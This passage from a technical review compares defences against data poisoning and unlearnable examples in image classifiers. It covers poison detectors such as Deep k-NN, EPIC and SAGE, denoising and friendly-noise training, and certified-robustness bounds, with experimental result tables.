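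The totals are also oddly similar, at 495 and 494 deleted images. Deep k-NN doesn't delete a fixed number of images, and in the tests that *SAGE* reports, it deleted about 187 clean ones whatever the attack. The re-test may have deleted a fixed number of the most suspicious images, though Hong and colleagues don't mention this. A fixed number would partly explain why 464 clean images were deleted, but the contrast between 31 and 431 poisons would remain.

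### Comparing each image with whole classes

De Gaspari and colleagues' detector examines several depths of the network instead of only the last feature layer. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their mean and variance. The detector records these two statistics for every channel at every such layer, for each image and each class. For each class, it adds up the distances between the image's statistics and the class's, and it deletes the image if the nearest class doesn't match its label.

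The method doesn't need any images known to be clean, and it includes the poisons when it computes their class's statistics. But it needs a pretrained network, so it can't yet protect training from scratch.

The main test trained a last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with poisoned ships aimed at frog targets. The poison budget was 14%, the L-infinity limits ran from 10/255 to 30/255, and only attacks that had succeeded without a defence counted. These are averages over four architectures:

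| attack | success after Deep k-NN | accuracy | success after class comparison | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | 8.4% | 89.5% | 2.9% | 89.6% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% | 87.4% | 4.2% | 89.6% |
| gradient matching | 47.7% | 87.4% | 4.0% | 89.6% |

Training on clean data alone also gave 89.6%. De Gaspari and colleagues don't report how many poisons or clean images the detector deleted, but they found that the poisons it mistook for clean images mostly had no effect on the model.

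The large poison budget helps explain why Deep k-NN did so badly. At 14% there were at least 70 poisons, more than the 50 clean images in each class. To keep them in the minority, k would have to exceed 140, but the recommended range for classes of this size is 50 to 100.

Gradient-matching poisons are also easier to detect when only the last layer is trained than when the whole network is trained from scratch. An image's last-layer gradient depends directly on its features, so a poison that matches the target's gradient must also move towards the target's features.

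### Dropping images whose gradients stand alone

Yang and colleagues' detector, EPIC, works during training. They argue that each effective poison's gradient moves along its own path from its base image's gradient towards the target's, so early in training it resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those of the other poisons. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups.

The developers first train the model normally for a few epochs. For each class, EPIC then picks the 10% to 30% of images whose gradients best represent the rest. It assigns every image to the representative with the most similar gradient and drops any representative with no other image assigned to it. It repeats these steps every few epochs. To save time, it uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer. It doesn't need clean data or a pretrained network.

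Against gradient matching from scratch at 8/255, the lightest setting lowered attack success from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. The strongest setting lowered them to 0.7% and 87.1%. Against Sleeper Agent at 16/255, success fell from 78.5% to 11.6%.

In *SAGE*'s test of gradient matching at 16/255, EPIC deleted about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images but only 60 of the 500 poisons. Deleting as many images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. Even so, the attack succeeded in only 5% of trials, which fits the claim that few poisons matter and that the rest go undetected in large groups.

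Small datasets are a bigger problem for EPIC. With 500 training images, De Gaspari and colleagues found that it stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from 89.5% to between 70% and 74% at its lightest setting. At its strongest setting, accuracy fell to as little as 16%. Yang and colleagues used all 50,000 images in their own transfer-learning tests. With only 50 images per class, a clean image is much more likely to be isolated from the others.

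### Starting from a few known poisons

SAGE relies on a few images that an expert has already identified as clean or poisoned. Its standard set has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, turns each image into a list of 256 features. Every other training image then gets a score,

score = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

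where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between its features and those of verified image j, gⱼ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the most similar images count. SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has one similarity score with both poisons and another with all 20 clean images. For the two poisons to outweigh ten times as many clean images, the image's similarity to the poisons must exceed its similarity to the clean images by at least ln(10)/τ. With τ = 13, one of the values *SAGE* reports, the gap is about 0.18.

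The paper compares the detectors on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. These are the results at 16/255, averaged over 20 trials, so one trial changes the success rate by five points:

| attack | detector | poisons removed | clean images removed | attack success | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | none | 0 | 0 | 25% | 94.6% |
| | Deep k-NN | 85 | 188 | 10% | 94.3% |
| | EPIC | 454 | 8,736 | 0% | 94.7% |
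| | SAGE | 497 | 272 | 0% | 93.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | none | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Deep k-NN | 176 | 188 | 0% | 93.9% |
| | EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% | 94.6% |
| | SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% | 93.8% |
| gradient matching | none | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| | Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| | EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |
| | SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons in every row. The number of images removed is more reliable evidence than the success rates. Deep k-NN apparently stopped gradient matching after deleting fewer than 0.5% of the images, but accuracy also fell by nearly five points, much as it did in Hong and colleagues' re-test. A control that deleted the same number of randomly chosen images would show how much of the effect came from the filter.

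SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. It cut the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. When the verified clean images weren't spread evenly over the classes, it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Finding the first two poisons may be the hardest step. If 1% of the images are poisons, an expert who recognised every one would have to inspect about 200 images to find two. *SAGE* cites an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this general kind. At that rate, annotators would have to inspect more than 1,400 images, and they would mistake most of the poisons for clean images. *SAGE* doesn't test what happens when a poison gets into the verified clean set.

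### How the limit affects detection

A larger L-infinity limit makes the poisons easier for Deep k-NN to find. The same set of tests gives these averages for the number of poisons removed out of 500:

| attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | 34 | 85 | 115 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 65 | 176 | 219 |
| gradient matching | 19 | 39 | 56 |

A larger radius probably lets each poison move further into the target's class in feature space, where its label differs from those around it. SAGE found at least 480 poisons on average at each of the three radii.

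None of these studies compares detection under L2 and L-infinity limits. Hong and colleagues built poisons under both norms but ran Deep k-NN only on the L-infinity ones. An L2 limit matched to an L-infinity limit allows every poison the L-infinity limit does, so its hardest poisons to detect must be at least as hard as those under L-infinity. The poisons an ordinary L2 attack produces could still be easier to find, especially if they move further in feature space. Testing this would require running the same attack and detector under both norms and counting the poisons the detector removes.

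### Datasets in which every image carries noise

An unlearnable dataset may have no clean majority for a filter to use as a reference, but its noise has to be easy to learn. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) therefore tests for noise by training a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, on the whole dataset. Such a model fits only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so a training accuracy above 70% suggests that the images contain noise.

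With a different random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 changes added to each class, a linear model classified 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. A theorem also shows that this kind of noise makes a dataset linearly separable if the images are large enough. But for 32-by-32 images at 8/255, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of separability is below zero, so the evidence at that size is experimental.

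When random crops and flips break the linear pattern, Zhu and colleagues use a two-layer network, because a three-layer one would fit clean images too well to tell the datasets apart. In another test, they add 0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and train a larger network on the shifted images. The shift disrupts what the network learns from clean photographs but barely affects the noise. In one comparison, accuracy on held-out perturbed images stayed above 90% under such shifts for all five kinds of noise, including error-minimising and autoregressive noise.

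These tests classify a dataset as a whole. In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) separate perturbed images from clean ones in a mixed dataset, using the fact that a network adapts to the perturbed images sooner. A data owner therefore faces a conflict, because noise that is easy enough to learn that it distracts a network also tends to be easy to detect.

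### Attackers who expect a detector

An attacker who knows which detector the developers use can build poisons to get past it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded anomaly detectors by placing poisons close together or by including evasion as a goal when searching for poisons. Against Deep k-NN, an attacker may need only enough poisons to outvote the clean neighbours.

The papers that introduced these four filters don't test poisons optimised to evade them. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their main gradient-matching test used poisons that were already public. They argue that evading EPIC would require effective poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training, and that searching for them would take a great deal of computation. They leave open whether an attacker could get the same result by choosing suitable base images.

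*SAGE* discusses an attacker who makes the poisons as different from one another as possible, so that two known poisons give little help in finding the rest. This attacker wouldn't need access to the detector's network or knowledge of which images the expert had verified. Each poison would probably be less effective, because it would also have to differ from the others while staying within the same radius, but the paper leaves measuring this reduction in effectiveness to future work.

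## Removing bounded perturbations and proving they cannot matter

A developer who can't find the poisoned images can add noise or compression to every training image. A perturbation of 8 or 16 levels is small compared with the damage a photograph can take and remain recognizable, so this treatment may disrupt the poisons and leave the images usable. Because the perturbations have a known limit, a developer can also try to prove that none within that limit could have changed a given prediction.

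### Why a poison breaks before the picture does

A poison depends on a precise pattern of thousands of small changes. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) plots how closely a training image's gradient matches the attacker's as the image's perturbation varies. For some images, the match is good only in narrow regions. A poison has to lie in one of them, so a little extra noise can push it out.

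Noise doesn't erase the perturbation, though. Suppose someone knows the exact perturbation δ and wants to tell whether a noisy image contains it. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel value, the best possible test is right with probability

Φ(‖δ‖₂ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 0.1 and an L2 norm of 1.74, the most that an 8/255 limit allows on CIFAR-10, the value in brackets is 8.7, and the test is practically never wrong. Noise defeats existing poisons because they are fragile, and someone who built sturdier ones might get them through.

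### Denoising the training set

Hong and colleagues add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noisy images back into clean ones. For each training image x, they compute

√α · x + √(1−α) · noise, with (1−α)/α = σ²

which is the image plus noise of size σ, scaled down slightly. The diffusion model cleans the result in one step, and the developers train on the cleaned images with the original labels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 means a typical change of about 25 levels. (Diffusion models usually work on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.1 is about 13 levels.) The developers can use a publicly available diffusion model, but someone must have trained it on enough clean images of a similar kind.

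In transfer learning on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 was enough. Bullseye Polytope fell from 100% success to 0% under the L-infinity limit and to 4% under L2, and accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. Training from scratch was harder to protect. These results are for attackers who know the network:

| σ | accuracy | Witches' Brew, L-infinity | Witches' Brew, L2 | Sleeper Agent, L-infinity | Sleeper Agent, L2 |
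|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 92% | 65% | 71% | 35% | 40.5% |
| 0.1 | 84–87% | 9% | 54% | 17% | 66.5% |
| 0.25 | 72–73% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | 46–47% | 9% | 11% | 9.5% | 13% |

At σ = 0.1, Witches' Brew nearly stopped working under L-infinity but kept most of its strength under L2. Sleeper Agent under L2 became more successful, by more than chance would explain. Stopping most of the L2 attacks took σ = 0.25, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points. More noise than that is pointless here, because at 46% accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone would give about 6% of targets the attacker's label.

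Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection, reduces the accuracy loss. Pretraining raised accuracy at σ = 0.25 from 71.9% to 79.0% against Witches' Brew under L-infinity, and no attack succeeded. But Witches' Brew succeeded only 14% of the time against the pretrained network even without denoising, which means much of the protection came from pretraining.

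Light denoising also failed in one transfer-learning test on Tiny ImageNet, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1. Hong and colleagues report that raising σ to 0.25 cut the attack's success rate to between 10% and 15%.

### Why L2 poisons might survive better

Nobody seems to have tested why the L2 versions of the from-scratch attacks are harder to remove. Larger perturbations may be part of the reason, since some of the L2 radii exceeded the matched value. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest radii were mainly for transfer learning, where σ = 0.1 worked well under both norms.

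The change may also be more concentrated under an L2 limit, which lets an attacker move some pixel values by 50 or 100 levels. A denoiser might treat changes that large as part of the picture and keep them. An L-infinity limit of 16/255 keeps every change below the typical noise at σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Another possibility is that L2 poisons are smoother. Independent noise of 25 levels shrinks to about 3 when averaged over a block of 64 pixels, but a uniform shift of 8 levels across the block stays at 8. Smooth changes therefore survive this kind of noise better than fine-grained ones. The L-infinity version of Witches' Brew uses only the sign of each update, so weak and strong directions get equal steps, which could make its perturbations grainier. Comparing the poisons before and after denoising, pixel by pixel and at different scales, would help distinguish these explanations.

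### Noise that does little harm

Random noise damages the features a network needs as well as the poisons. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman try to put the noise where it does least damage. After five epochs of training, they look for the largest "friendly" noise ν on each image x that barely changes the network's output:

minimise KL(F(x + ν), F(x)) − λ‖ν‖₂ subject to ‖ν‖∞ ≤ 16/255

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the network's output probabilities have moved, and the second term rewards larger noise. The resulting noise leaves sensitive parts of the picture almost untouched and changes the rest as much as the limit allows. An attacker's changes to the sensitive parts could survive this noise, so the defense also adds fresh random noise of up to about 16 levels at every training step.

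Against gradient matching at 16/255, the defense reduced attack success from 75% to 0% in 20 trials, and accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. Uniform random noise of up to 32 levels, without friendly noise, also gave 0% success and 91.6% accuracy, so the friendly noise may matter less than the defense's name suggests. Other kinds of random noise at that strength lowered accuracy by about two more points.

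Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can't adapt to the random part of the defence, because it takes one of two values at each of p pixels, which gives 2^p possible patterns. This argument is weak, since an attacker doesn't need to try them all. Attackers already cope with random crops and flips by averaging over a sample of them. When Liu and colleagues had Sleeper Agent average over a sample of the random patterns, its success against the defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%. The standard errors were eight or nine percentage points, so the test can't show whether the improvement is real.

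Adversarial training should also help, because a network that no longer reacts strongly to small pixel changes gives a poisoner less to work with. Hong and colleagues compared it with the two noise-based defences at an L-infinity limit of 16/255, along with DP-SGD, which caps each image's influence on a training step and adds noise to the gradient. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy:

| defence | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
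|---|---|---|---|
| denoising, σ = 0.1 | 0%, 93.3% | 9%, 86.5% | 17%, 86.1% |
| friendly noise | 10%, 90.2% | 8%, 87.6% | 14%, 87.4% |
| adversarial training | 96%, 90.3% | 2%, 66.5% | 6%, 69.0% |
| DP-SGD | 7%, 93.9% | 4%, 76.0% | 5%, 74.8% |

Friendly noise did slightly better than denoising against both from-scratch attacks, but the differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. Adversarial training stopped those attacks but lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, and it hardly affected Bullseye Polytope. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the training adds little to them. A simpler explanation also applies if the developers retrain only the last layer, since the features the attacker exploited never change.

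These figures depend heavily on the settings. When Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training themselves, accuracy was 92.0%, but gradient matching still succeeded 60% of the time. The two groups probably trained against perturbations of different strengths. Liu and colleagues also found friendly noise much less effective in transfer learning, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and accuracy fell to 79%.

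A more specialised form of adversarial training builds new poisons at every step and trains the network to resist them. Its strongest version matched friendly noise, with 0% attack success and 91.3% accuracy, but took four and a half hours, compared with 37 minutes for friendly noise. It might also protect mainly against the kind of poison it trains on.

### Making unlearnable data useful again

Unlearnable data is a harder case, because every image may carry noise and the developers have to recover the real features from all of them. JPEG compression is the treatment that takes the least effort. It splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. This removes much of the added noise, along with some real detail. Converting images to greyscale removes noise that relies on colour.

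Wang and colleagues combine several treatments in ECLIPSE, which assumes that the developers have some clean images, equal to 4% of the training set on CIFAR-10. They train a diffusion model on copies of those images and use it to denoise the perturbed data. They then turn 40% of the images grey at random and add a little more noise. These are ResNet-18's accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

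| treatment | error-minimising noise | adversarial noise | autoregressive noise | clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.6% | 26.2% | 10.6% | 95.0% |
| adversarial training | 68.3% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 89.6% |
| JPEG compression | 78.4% | 80.8% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 90.4% |

The last column matters because developers often won't know whether a dataset is unlearnable. Compressing clean data lowers accuracy by nearly ten points, about twice as much as ECLIPSE does. On ImageNet, however, JPEG compression and ECLIPSE performed almost equally, averaging 61.9% and 62.1% over clean data and three kinds of noise.

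Diffusion alone gave 84.0% on autoregressive noise but only 27.5% on error-minimising noise. Greyscale alone gave 38.6% and 88.4% respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the patterns. Error-minimising noise is smooth and works mostly through colour, so it disappears slowly under random noise, while autoregressive noise is fine-grained and disappears quickly.

They also prove that adding Gaussian noise never makes the distributions of perturbed and clean images easier to tell apart, as measured by the KL divergence. This holds for any perturbation, but a developer can't use it to determine how much noise is enough or whether the images will still be usable.

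The 2,000 clean images that ECLIPSE uses on CIFAR-10 could train a classifier on their own, so its accuracy should be compared with what clean images achieve alone. The earlier experiments with mixed data reached 75% accuracy from 2,500 clean images, so ECLIPSE does recover information from the perturbed images. It can also reduce accuracy. One kind of noise barely worked on ResNet-18, leaving accuracy at 86.6%, and ECLIPSE lowered it to 77.2%.

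This defence depends on the norm limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ECLIPSE is much less effective against unlearnable data made by blurring or filtering images with no limit on the change. They say this is because diffusion models cannot remove such changes.

### What noise can prove

A defence that stops seven known attacks may fail against a new one, but a certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including ones nobody has thought of.

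Hong and colleagues' certificate uses randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019 to defend against attacks on test images. The model's developers add noise to the whole training set, denoise it, train a model and record its label for one test image. They repeat this many times with fresh noise and take the most common label as the prediction. Let p be the probability that a model trained this way gives that label.

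Now suppose an attacker shifts the dataset by a total L2 distance D. The possible noisy datasets form a bell-shaped cloud around the original, and the shift moves the cloud by D/σ standard deviations. Datasets that lead to the winning label make up a share p of the cloud. The attacker gains most if all of them lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from, behind a flat boundary Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the point with 99% of the bell curve below it, about 2.33. After the shift, the winning label's share is still at least

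Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

This stays above one half, so the label keeps its majority, as long as

D < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A shift of 0.3 could lower the label's share from 99% to 87% at worst, and one of 0.58 could lower it to 50%.

The argument works for any training method, because denoising and training only determine which noisy datasets lead to which label. Developers who have only the poisoned dataset can also use it by computing the radius around that dataset. If the clean dataset lies within the radius, it would have led to the same prediction. The certificate doesn't cover backdoors, since a trigger changes the test image too.

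### How little the radius covers

The radius applies to the whole dataset, not to each image. If an attacker alters 500 images by an L2 distance of 3.48 each, the combined distance is

√500 × 3.48 ≈ 78

or about 134 times the certified 0.58. Hong and colleagues define the distance as the sum of the images' norms, which would be 1,740. The certificate holds under either definition, because the sum is never smaller than the combined L2 distance.

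A total L2 change of 0.58 would let an attacker change every value in one CIFAR-10 image by about 2.7 levels. Spread over 500 images, it would let the attacker change about 44 of each image's 3,072 values by one level. Hong and colleagues say their guarantee covers an L-infinity change of 2 levels. Changing every value by 2 levels gives an L2 norm of 0.43 for one image but 9.7 for 500, so their description fits only one poison or very few.

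Training more models doesn't help much. If all 10,000 models trained at σ = 0.25 gave the same label, the developers could be 99.9% confident that p was at least 0.9993, but the radius would still be only 0.80. Raising σ doesn't help either, since a radius of 78 at p = 0.99 would require noise 33 times as large as the range from black to white.

The proof therefore doesn't explain the fall in attack success from 65% to 9%. In those tests, Hong and colleagues also trained an ensemble of only four models, far fewer than a certificate needs. They acknowledge the gap between the guarantee and the measured results, and say it is smaller when denoising is used against attacks on test images, where a model with a guaranteed accuracy of 50% might reach 55% against the best practical attack.

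The proof is probably too conservative, and the attacks are probably too weak. The proof allows for the worst possible arrangement of outcomes across about 150 million pixel values and does not use the fact that only 1% of the images changed. The attacks were not designed to produce poisons that survive denoising.

Some certificates hold however much each poisoned image is changed and limit only the number of poisons. To get such a certificate, developers split the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so an altered image can change only one vote. With 250 models, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 124 changed votes, so this gives no guarantee against 500 poisons. When Hong and colleagues tested a refined version with 250 models, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded 10% of the time and accuracy was 70.2%.

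### Following every possible set of weights

Smoothing suits L2 limits because Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction. An L-infinity limit gives each pixel value its own range, so a developer can instead try to track how those ranges affect the weights during training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this by keeping a lower and an upper bound for every weight. Each training step bounds the gradients that any allowed poisoning could produce and widens the weights' ranges to match. If every set of weights within the final ranges gives a test image the same label, no allowed poisoning can change that label.

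Suppose a weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient lies between 0.4 and 0.6. After one step, the weight lies between 0.94 and 0.96. If the next gradient lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the weight then lies between 0.87 and 0.93. In general,

new width = old width + learning rate × width of the gradient's range

so the ranges never shrink, even if real training would pull the weights back together. The method also assumes the worst for every weight at once, which no single set of poisons could achieve.

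This limits the guarantees to small models or short training. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict household electricity use. For images, they retrained only the dense layer of a small network with two convolutional layers to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. When about 500 of the 6,000 images in each batch could be poisoned, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before retraining once the limit exceeded 0.02 per pixel value, or about 5/255. The guarantee still covers far more poisoning than the smoothing certificate does, but the task was easier and the network's features had already been trained robustly.

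Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, get tighter ranges by tracking how quantities depend on one another. In their example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and a tiny network computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Bounding the terms separately gives 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 4 for the second, which puts the output between −4 and 2. The true maximum is 0, because x₁ − x₂ can't exceed x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are positive or zero. MIBP-Cert finds such limits by solving two exact optimisation problems per weight at each training step, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so each step would take about 22 million problems. The method keeps only the ranges between steps, because treating the whole training run exactly would take too much computation.

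*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* writes the allowed poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, with L-infinity limits on the inputs. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, call a method sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. Methods that keep only ranges are sound but incomplete. Solving the single problem fully is sound and complete, and also produces the strongest possible attack. The result holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data.

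The experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples with at most ten features each. The largest dataset has 3,200 input values, about as many as one CIFAR-10 image. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which label changes were worst only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. When time runs out, the solver still gives a valid but looser bound. The experiments changed labels or replaced whole examples, so they don't test clean-label perturbations, although the formulation allows them.
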